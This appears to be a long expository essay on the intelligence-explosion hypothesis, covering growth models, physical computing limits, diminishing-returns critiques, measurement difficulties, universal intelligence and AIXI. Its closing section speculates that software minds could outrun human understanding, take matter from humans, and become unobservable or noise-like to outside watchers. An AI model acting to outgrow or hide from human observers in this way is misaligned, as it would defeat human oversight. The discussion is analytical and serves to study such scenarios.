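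The floor removes the singularity, since infinitely many one-month loops would take forever. It also ends the super-exponential growth in the long run, because speed then doubles only once a month. For growth to stay super-exponential, each monthly loop would have to multiply speed by a larger factor than the last. Growth is still fast with the floor, and the doublings would continue unless speed had a ceiling. In the original model, computers become a million times as fast as at the start about two minutes before month 48. With the floor, they reach that speed at month 61.5.

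## Where would the growth level off, and could we tell in advance?

The laws of physics limit a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10^34 times as many operations per second as a human brain carries out, so computing power has a very high ceiling. A self-improving system might stall long before reaching it. It is hard to tell from past growth where growth will level off, because a ceiling has almost no effect on the curve until growth is close to it.

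### How a ceiling bends the curve

Logistic growth is exponential growth with a correction:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. The correction removes 1% of the growth when A is at 1% of the ceiling, half at the inflexion point, and all of it at the ceiling. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling has fewer than seven doublings left, so if it doubles a hundred times in all, its growth rate stays within 1% of a pure exponential's for more than ninety of them.

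Ord applies the same kind of correction to faster growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² − A⁴/1,000,000. Without the second term, A would become infinite at time 1, but the second term keeps it below 1,000. A reaches 100 at about time 0.99 either way, because the second term has reduced the growth rate by only 1% at that point. This is bounded acceleration, in which growth speeds up for a time and then levels off below a finite ceiling. Someone who ignored the second term would wrongly predict that A becomes infinite, but would be nearly right about when it first grows a hundredfold.

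Limits can apply to the rate of growth as well as to capability itself. If the amount capability can rise each year is capped, the curve approaches a straight line, or an exponential if the cap is on the percentage rise. A minimum generation time can have either effect, depending on whether each generation adds a fixed amount of capability or multiplies it by a fixed factor. In both cases growth continues, but the percentage growth rate stops rising.

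### What could set the ceiling

The highest ceiling on Ord's list is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose games that are stacked against it, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. Some definitions of intelligence also have a built-in maximum. Resources set a lower limit. A mind that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.

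Other limits come from the technology. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a chip than some other kind of program would. Training data could also run short, particularly for skills that people can't easily put into words. An explosion may also stop before it reaches any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. For example, the system's growing complexity might eventually cancel out each further improvement.

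Ord complains that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume that only the limit of intelligence itself could stop it, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If something stops the process earlier, that description is wrong. Two intelligence explosions with different hardware or starting systems might also end at different levels.

He thinks it plausible that the generation time would reach its minimum before capability reached its ceiling. In that case, capability would first grow exponentially at a human pace, while people did all the research. As AI systems took over the work, the generation time would fall towards machine speeds and the growth rate would climb, making growth super-exponential. Once the generation time couldn't fall any further, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential. Eventually growth would slow as capability neared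 its ceiling.

Growth looks like the approach to a singularity only while the generation time is falling. The later exponential phase also depends on each loop multiplying capability by a constant factor, and on the ceiling being high enough for growth to reach that phase. If the ceiling is low, growth could level off while the generation time is still falling.

### How much computing physics allows

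Energy limits how fast anything can compute. A computer works by moving from one distinguishable physical state to another, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each change, which is shorter when the system has more energy. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the resulting limit for a one-kilogram computer. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

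Hans-Joachim Bremermann published a similar limit in the 1960s. His figure, c²/h, is about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's number. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd based his own figure on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which uses a system's average energy.

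The limit doesn't depend on how the computer works. Splitting the energy among more components makes each one slower, so the total speed stays the same. But the computer can't use all of that speed to run one train of thought faster. Lloyd's one-litre computer would be roughly ten centimetres wide. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to travel that far, and in that time the computer would perform almost 2 × 10^41 operations. Nearly all of the work would therefore have to happen in parallel, without waiting for results from distant parts of the computer.

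Memory has its own limit, which depends on how many different states the matter can be in. If the kilogram became pure radiation filling a litre, it could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees. The better-known Bekenstein bound is much looser. It implies that a region can't hold more information than a black hole with the same surface area, which for a one-litre sphere is about 7 × 10^67 bits. A black hole of that size would weigh as much as seven Earths, so the bound has little practical relevance to a kilogram of matter.

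Lloyd doesn't claim that engineers will ever reach these limits. In an ordinary laptop, almost all of the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and billions of electrons register each bit. Computers need some of that redundancy to correct errors. He notes, however, that small quantum computers had already reached the minimum time for flipping a single bit.

Heat is a closer limit for computers that work as today's do. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A facility that draws one gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. Jafari and colleagues use limits of this kind, along with limits on memory and communication, to argue that capping a facility's power can rule out runaway growth. However, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information,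 and as Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid such operations in principle. A facility that has reached its maximum rate of erasure could therefore still increase the amount of useful work it does per erasure.

Using more matter would raise all of these totals. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, which turns ever more matter into computers. The inward explosion ends at "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter, and the outward one ends when no more matter is within reach.

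Outward growth also slows in percentage terms long before it ends. Nothing can expand faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before. After 1,000 years of expansion at light speed, the next doubling would take about 260 years. Growth in resources would then be slower than exponential, however intelligent the machines directing it were.

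### How long it would take to use up the headroom

Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second. Going from 10^16 to Lloyd's limit takes about 115 doublings. In the speed explosion, where doubling times keep halving, all 115 take just under four years. With the one-month minimum from the previous section, all but the first five take a month each, so the total is about 13 years.

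The table compares this ceiling with two lower ones. All rows start from 10^16 operations per second.

| Ceiling | Doublings | Each doubling takes two years | Times halve, with a one-month minimum | Times halve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million times the brain | 20 | 40 years | 5.1 years | just under 4 years |
| One gigawatt, one erased bit per operation | 45 | 90 years | 7.2 years | just under 4 years |
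| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram | 115 | 230 years | 13 years | just under 4 years |

If doubling times could shrink forever, the height of the ceiling would barely affect when growth reached it. With a minimum doubling time, the height matters much more, because every extra factor of a thousand adds about ten months. Growth speeds up only during the first five doublings in that column. About 110 of the 115 doublings up to Lloyd's limit would therefore belong to Ord's fast exponential phase and the flattening at the end. The calculation leaves out the extra time that the flattening would take.

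These figures are very rough. Estimates for the brain count arithmetic operations on long numbers, and each operation takes many of the simple logical steps that Lloyd counts. His computer would also have to turn its entire mass into usable energy, control it perfectly and get rid of the heat from correcting errors. If these problems made the practical limit a billion billion times lower, there would be about 55 doublings, which would take eight years with the one-month minimum. Operations per second also don't measure intelligence. The calculation shows that physics allows an enormous increase in computing, but not that anyone could find a way to use it or that the doublings would continue.

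Better software also lets computers do more with the same chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the classic scenario as a feedback loop in AI software. How far such a loop could go depends on how much less efficient today's programs are than the best possible ones, and nobody knows how to calculate that gap.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the distance. They asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the brain and to guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors called the estimates of the limit "especially speculative". He accepted that the uncertainty was far larger than their simulations had allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic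 explosions more likely. It could also make an early stall more likely, because the guesses may be too high as well as too low.

### Would diminishing returns stop it sooner?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would then stay fast through the several orders of magnitude needed to get far beyond it. In the 2024 version of his paper, he changed his description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" to "undersupported". He argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion haven't met the burden of proof, not that an explosion is physically impossible.

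Much of Thorstad's case rests on good ideas becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chip making fell to an eighteenth of what it had been, and chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers about every two years, by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that replacing people with AI researchers wouldn't solve the problem, because the easy discoveries would still run out. He writes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

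The chip figures are weaker evidence against a speed explosion than they seem. At one doubling every two years, there were 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The research needed per doubling rose eighteenfold over that time, or about 14% with each doubling. But in a speed explosion, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do in a given time. After 115 doublings, the research needed for the next one would have grown by a factor of about five million, while research capacity would have grown by a factor of 4 × 10^34. In the previous section's model, this means that fishing out occurs but is much weaker than the growth in the number of researchers.

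This reply assumes that twice as much research effort produces twice as many results, that the 14% stays constant, and that thinking is the only thing research needs. The last assumption is the weakest, because the money spent on chips paid for factories and machines as well as researchers, and faster researchers don't speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks addresses this weakness. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But a bottleneck like this would only slow the speed explosion. If a tenth of the work in the first two-year doubling never got any faster, each doubling would eventually take about 2.4 months, and the 115 doublings would take about 27 years instead of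 four. Halting it would require something like a step that takes longer with each doubling or a resource that runs out.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had instead grown in proportion to transistor numbers, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept.

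For chess and Go, though, the result depends on the choice of scale. Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, and Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each year, which is exponential growth. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence, so Thorstad's chess figures don't establish whether progress is slow or explosive.

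Some philosophers have replied by defending a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in answer to recent critics, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI systems enough to matter for safety. In Ord's example of how this could happen, AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The curve would have the same shape as before, but a decade of progress would happen every year.

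The tenfold speed-up in these replies is compatible with most of what Thorstad says, because he is arguing against sustained acceleration that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

One of the central assumptions in *Rebooting the singularity* is that twice as much effective computing power is roughly equal to twice as many AI researchers. In an online discussion, a critic objected that the copies would all be identical, whereas human colleagues bring different ideas and training. The paper's co-author replied that copies of an imagined talented machine learning researcher, Ava, could retrain and develop new ideas, while a laboratory that hired more people would have to settle for less and less able ones. The critic accepted that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind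 spots. Neither had data on how much these shared blind spots would matter, which affects how quickly extra AI researchers stop being useful.

### What measurements can show

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population. If the trend had continued, the population would have become infinite in 2026. The population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The hyperbola's good fit to past data gave no indication that growth would soon slow.

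Ord shows that the problem extends beyond this example. Whether growth is singular depends on how fast capability would grow at every level from the present one to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range of levels. Growth could become much stronger or weaker above that range. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no finite set of data can therefore confirm or rule out a singularity.

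Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow super-exponentially but would not reach infinity on any finite date.

Thorstad makes much the same point against Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was a somewhat better designer than the average person and helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single point on a curve, from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high later. But his own figures on drugs and chips are local evidence too, so by the same reasoning they can't establish that growth will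 stop.

Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They propose that AI developers keep records of capability and resources, and estimate the exponent r from how much faster capability grows as it rises. A value above 1 would be a warning. They would repeat the estimate with a separate set of benchmarks to check that the results agree. But their theorem requires r to stay above 1 at all higher levels of capability, and a developer's records cover only the levels its systems have already reached.

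Another difficulty is that capability can't go to infinity on their proposed scale. The scale measures how close a system's errors on a set of tasks are to the lowest achievable error, so a system that reached the minimum on every task would get the highest possible score. The test could still detect rapid growth towards that maximum, or the kind of singularity that their definition allows at a finite level.

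Noisy estimates are a further obstacle. *Rebooting the singularity* draws on a survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), who estimated how much extra progress additional research produces in several areas of software. For this measure too, a value above 1 means that growth would accelerate. One of the ranges, after correction of a misprint, runs from 0.82 to 2.42 with 90% confidence. Each doubling would take longer than the one before at the bottom of that range but less time at the top, where growth in a continuous model would reach infinity in finite time. Ord warns that if the measured values are anywhere near the border between these outcomes, it will be extremely hard to determine what happens next.

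The best-known measure of general AI progress is similarly ambiguous. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. That looks like faster-than-exponential growth, but METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and it considers any estimate above that unreliable.

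Longer tasks wouldn't remove Ord's main objection. He compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each minute of work, it runs for 100 minutes on average before failing. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 minutes, and if it falls to zero, the average becomes infinite. Measured by average time to failure, the system has passed through a singularity, even though its reliability per minute has only risen from 99% to 100%. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it comes from how the thing is measured rather than from the thing itself.

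A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task METR uses, but it could still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. A large rise in the time horizon also needn't shorten the generation time, and a strict singularity can't happen unless the generation time shortens.

Ord suggests tracking the generation time, perhaps by requiring leading AI companies to report how long each loop takes. He is most interested in the initial training of new models and the later stage where they practise on problems with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, growth could not reach infinity in a finite time, even if each new model was a bigger improvement than the last. We still wouldn't know how high the growth could go.

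## Is there a greatest possible intelligence?

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, although machines could in principle come as close to its score as you like. The existence of a highest score doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because the same progress can level off on one scale and go to infinity on another.

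### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this definition into a formula. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

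The universal intelligence measure is the agent's average success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

- Υ (upsilon) is the score.
- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. It can involve chance, as the coin game does, as long as a computer could work out the probabilities.
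- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

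The weights have to be unequal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, and intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58.

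The score can't exceed 1 because the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. (The weights do because no program on the reference machine is the beginning of a longer one.) Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the environments include a heaven, which gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and a hell, which never gives any. Every agent therefore scores more than 0 and less than 1.

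Legg and Hutter chose to cap the total reward an agent can collect. Without some limit, agents could collect endless reward in many environments, and nobody could compare the totals. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards, but an agent that discounts by 5% per step hardly plans beyond 20 steps, and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Capping the total avoids this problem. The ceiling of 1 therefore comes from how the measure counts rewards, and doesn't show that intelligence itself has a limit.

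The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. It still fails at some very simple tasks, such as alternating between "up" and "down" for a reward, because the table doesn't include its own previous move. A learner with a longer memory can solve that task. One that also plans two steps ahead does better still, because it will give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

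### The agent at the top

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, it calculates how probable each environment is, given its weight and everything that has happened so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures.

AIXI makes the best possible bets, but it can still lose. Legg and Hutter use an example to distinguish intelligence from success. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will always say yes. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, the intelligent player will die, while a player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive.

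No computer can run AIXI because no computer can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would need to know what all the shorter ones do, but no general method can tell you which of them will ever finish. Even if K were computable, working through all possible futures would be hopeless in practice.

AIXI comes first because of how Legg and Hutter built their measure. Hutter had already defined AIXI, and the two derived the measure from an ordering of agents that he had constructed to match AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) equates having the highest score with being "Bayes optimal", which means maximising expected reward under the chosen weights. It adds that this isn't surprising given how Legg and Hutter defined the score. AIXI is therefore the greatest possible intelligence only if their definition is a good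 one.

Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Their proof uses a look-up table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history of the first k steps. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and less, so if k is large enough, what the agent does afterwards hardly affects its score. With ten possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the table is finite, so an agent that follows it is computable, even though nobody would know how to fill it in.

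There is no most intelligent machine. No computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close, so for every machine there is a better one. But a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of those programs must have the highest score.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the open world

To explore what a maximum would mean for an intelligence explosion, Hutter starts with worlds much smaller than ours. One consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, in which the goal is to win or at least not to lose. Perfect play is easy to reach, and programs have learned it by playing against themselves. After that, faster computers can't make anyone play more intelligently, so this world could have a speed explosion but not an intelligence explosion.

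Chess has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. No real computer can do this, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player, and it is easy to invent games that no computer built from all the matter within reach could play perfectly. He sees two obstacles to an intelligence explosion in a world of chess. Play can't get better than perfect, and getting closer to perfect is a matter of faster algorithms, while Hutter doesn't equate speed with intelligence.

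The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter allows that its richness, and therefore the scale of intelligence, might have no limit. On the universal intelligence measure, however, intelligence has a maximum, just as chess skill has a maximum in perfect play. AIXI reaches that maximum, which machines can approach but never match.

### How a change of scale can create an infinity

Suppose a perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1, and the intelligence I of the best existing program rises steadily from 0 to 1 over some period, with no explosion. Hutter then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − I), which ranks them in the same order. On this scale, the best program reaches 2 halfway through the period, 100 when 1% of the time is left, and infinity at the end.

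Hutter accepts that this is a mathematical singularity but doubts that it is a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible. On that scale, a program that scores 0.001 higher than another is only slightly more intelligent, and a perfect program is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

The second scale also has a concrete meaning. If a system succeeds at each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks, then 1/(1 − p) is the expected number of tasks up to and including its first failure. The table shows what happens if p rises steadily from 0 to 1.

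| Time elapsed | Success rate p | Expected tasks up to the first failure | Base-10 logarithm of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Someone who wants to leave a system running unattended will care more about the third column than the second.

The infinity in the third column is a coordinate singularity, the kind that Ord warns could appear in METR's time horizon. He takes the term from the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, had one singularity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the event horizon is a coordinate singularity, which comes from the coordinates he used and disappears in better ones. No change of coordinates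 removes the one at the centre, so it is called an essential singularity.

Ord calls two measures of capability "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, so either both have a singularity or neither does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, which is why the last two columns of the table become infinite at the same moment. Before then, the logarithm can grow much more slowly. If capability squares itself at regular intervals, for example, it grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm only doubles each time, which is ordinary exponential growth.

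Converting an unlimited scale into a finite one removes the infinity. In the table, the success rate never goes above 1, although it describes the same system as the two columns that go to infinity.

Elo ratings in chess show both kinds of change. Ignoring draws, if a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise from 10:1 to 100:1 to 1,000:1, its Elo lead rises from 400 to 800 to 1,200 points. If the odds became infinite, so would the lead. Meanwhile, its chance of winning rises from 91% to 99% to 99.9%, and cannot exceed 100%. Even a perfect player would probably have a finite rating, because an opponent who moves at random will very occasionally pick the right moves.

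Changing the scale can remove any infinity. If a quantity A grows without limit, A / (A + 1) still stays below 1. Calling an infinity in intelligence essential therefore requires a reason to prefer some scales to others. Physicists have such a reason for black holes, because certain measures of curvature are the same in all coordinates. There is no agreed equivalent of these measures for intelligence. Ord points out that even people who agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence would still have to decide what numbers to give them.

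### Does a highest score rule out an explosion?

Ord's singularity theorem has two conditions. The condition on generation times doesn't depend on how we measure intelligence, but the requirement that the gains have an infinite sum does. That requirement always fails on the universal intelligence measure, because gains on that scale can't add up to more than 1. A strict singularity is impossible on this scale whatever the machines do, so we can't learn anything about them from its absence.

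An intelligence explosion only requires a rapid rise far beyond the human level. A ceiling on intelligence would prevent that if people were already close to it, or if the differences between human intelligence and the ceiling didn't matter much.

The remaining differences in score could matter a great deal. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive or gain power, just as a split second can decide a winner-take-all race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but the formula gives better support for the point. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^-301, so an agent that went from useless to perfect in that environment alone could gain at most that much. If everyone lived in that environment, the improvement would have enormous practical effects but barely change the score. An agent that improved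 in a vast number of environments at once would gain more.

Ratios between scores can be just as misleading. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose weights that give an agent that acts at random a score of exactly ½. Since AIXI scores below 1, it would then be less than twice as intelligent as the random agent. This counts against Hutter's preference for the original scale, which he uses to say how many times more intelligent one program is than another.

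Nobody knows where people are on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and thought only experiments could settle it.

Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum possible intelligence. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and the difference isn't just speed in either case. He sees no good reason why this sequence should end with us. Chalmers also thinks it unlikely that human processing is close to the limits of what is physically possible. But Hutter can't rule it out, because behaviour that once seemed irrational has often turned out to be rational given the right goal, so perhaps we are nearly perfect at achieving our goals. If so, machines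 with enormous computing power but no better access to the world than ours would be more intelligent than us, but not incomprehensibly so.

Knowing our position on the scale wouldn't settle whether there is room for Chalmers's AI++, a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Suppose the mouse scores 0.3 and the human 0.9. An equal step up from the human would lead to 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the mouse is at about 1.4 and the human at 10, so an equal step leads to about 18.6. That corresponds to 0.946 on the original scale, only slightly above the human. Whether AI++ is impossible or only slightly above us depends on which scale we use to measure "as far beyond".

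### Objections to the measure

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, much as a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any reference machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. The switch makes little difference to an agent that only makes predictions, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter accepted that a switch could change how agents rank, but expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor if the reference machines were simple.

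Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they constructed a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment with a built-in threat. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from the policy, it will never receive any reward again. An AIXI that uses these weights will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never tests the threat, so it never learns whether the threat is real. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a series of zeros and ones, this AIXI could stick with a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than random guessing.

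If the policy is bad enough, this AIXI gets close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary reference machine. On the strange machine, an agent that does nothing can get close to the highest possible score. Each reference machine has a most intelligent agent, but no agent is the most intelligent on all of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

The reference machine can even determine whether intelligence could rise gradually. Suppose it gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, so self-improvement could raise an agent's score substantially only in a single jump.

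These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by considering how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

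*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to favor simple ones. Yet without some unequal weighting, no agent would rank above the others. The "no free lunch" theorems show, roughly, that if all possible problems count equally, every algorithm does equally well on average. Some critics cite these theorems as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because their measure weights environments unequally. They are right, but the choice of weights then determines which agent ranks highest.

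The score is also very hard to measure. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it by testing agents in a large number of randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say the measure is hard to turn into a practical test because it is "only asymptotically computable". More computation brings an estimate closer to the true score, but there is no general way to tell how close it is, so nobody could use the score during an intelligence explosion to find out how much room for improvement was left.

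Finally, the measure takes no account of how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. They also accept that a gigantic look-up table would be intelligent if it performed well enough. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees. In Ord's summary, he argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. To measure it, one would divide a system's capability by what went into it, such as training data, built-in knowledge and computing.

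If computation counts as an input, AIXI goes from the top of the scale to the bottom, because it needs infinite computation to achieve a finite score. The two views agree more closely about data, because an agent that learns from fewer observations starts earning rewards sooner and so also scores higher on the universal intelligence measure.

On Chollet's view, a machine that gained abilities only because its builders gave it more chips and data might not have become more intelligent. An intelligence explosion would then require machines that could learn new skills from less and less data. This efficiency presumably has a maximum too, since no system can find out how a coin is biased without seeing some tosses.

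## Who would notice an intelligence explosion?

Outsiders, the biological humans who watch an intelligence explosion without taking part, would probably notice that something enormous was happening but might not understand it. Insiders, the software minds taking part, could notice it by comparing themselves with earlier versions. Hutter, however, argues that neither group might be able to observe an intelligence explosion. This affects whether it should be called a singularity, because he defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity.

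### The view from outside

Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, perhaps beginning with scanned human brains. These minds design better computers, and robots in ordinary factories build them. People outside the simulation soon become too slow to help, and can only watch, without understanding, as the factories transform matter.

In an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, the insiders' lives speed up until outsiders can't follow them live. Outsiders could record events and play them back slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. The table shows how far behind they would be in the speed explosion, where each doubling of speed takes the insiders two years of their own time. It assumes that an outsider watches the recording nonstop, slowed to the pace of ordinary human life.

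| Doublings completed | Time passed outside | Time passed inside | Recording still to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | none |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 10 years | 6.1 years |
| 10 | just under 4 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 20 | just under 4 years | 40 years | 36 years |

By the end of the fourth year, the viewer has only just seen the second doubling. Hutter expects the recording equipment would eventually be too slow as well, leaving outsiders to measure coarse properties such as heat. He doubts they would still connect these measurements with intelligence. They might see the process as an interesting physical object, like a black hole viewed from a safe distance, rather than as a society.

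The insiders could slow down and explain themselves, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information, even through a direct link to a computer. Artificial additions to the brain would raise that limit, but Hutter points out that they would eventually do almost all of the thinking, so the person would in effect have become an insider.

An outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers, is harder to miss because outsiders need the same matter. Hutter expects outsiders to lose the competition and flee, until the computers spread too fast for anyone to escape. Outsiders might not get much warning. If the expansion started 100 light years away and moved at 99% of the speed of light, the first light from it would arrive only about a year before the computers did.

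### Would it look like noise?

Hutter also argues from data compression. Compression programs shorten a file by finding patterns in it. In English, for example, a "q" is nearly always followed by a "u", so a program can usually leave the "u" out. A fully compressed file has no patterns left, since a program could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further. Such a file is indistinguishable from random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. Software minds would have good reasons to compress their data, such as saving memory, so Hutter suggests that their society might look more and more like noise as its intelligence grows.

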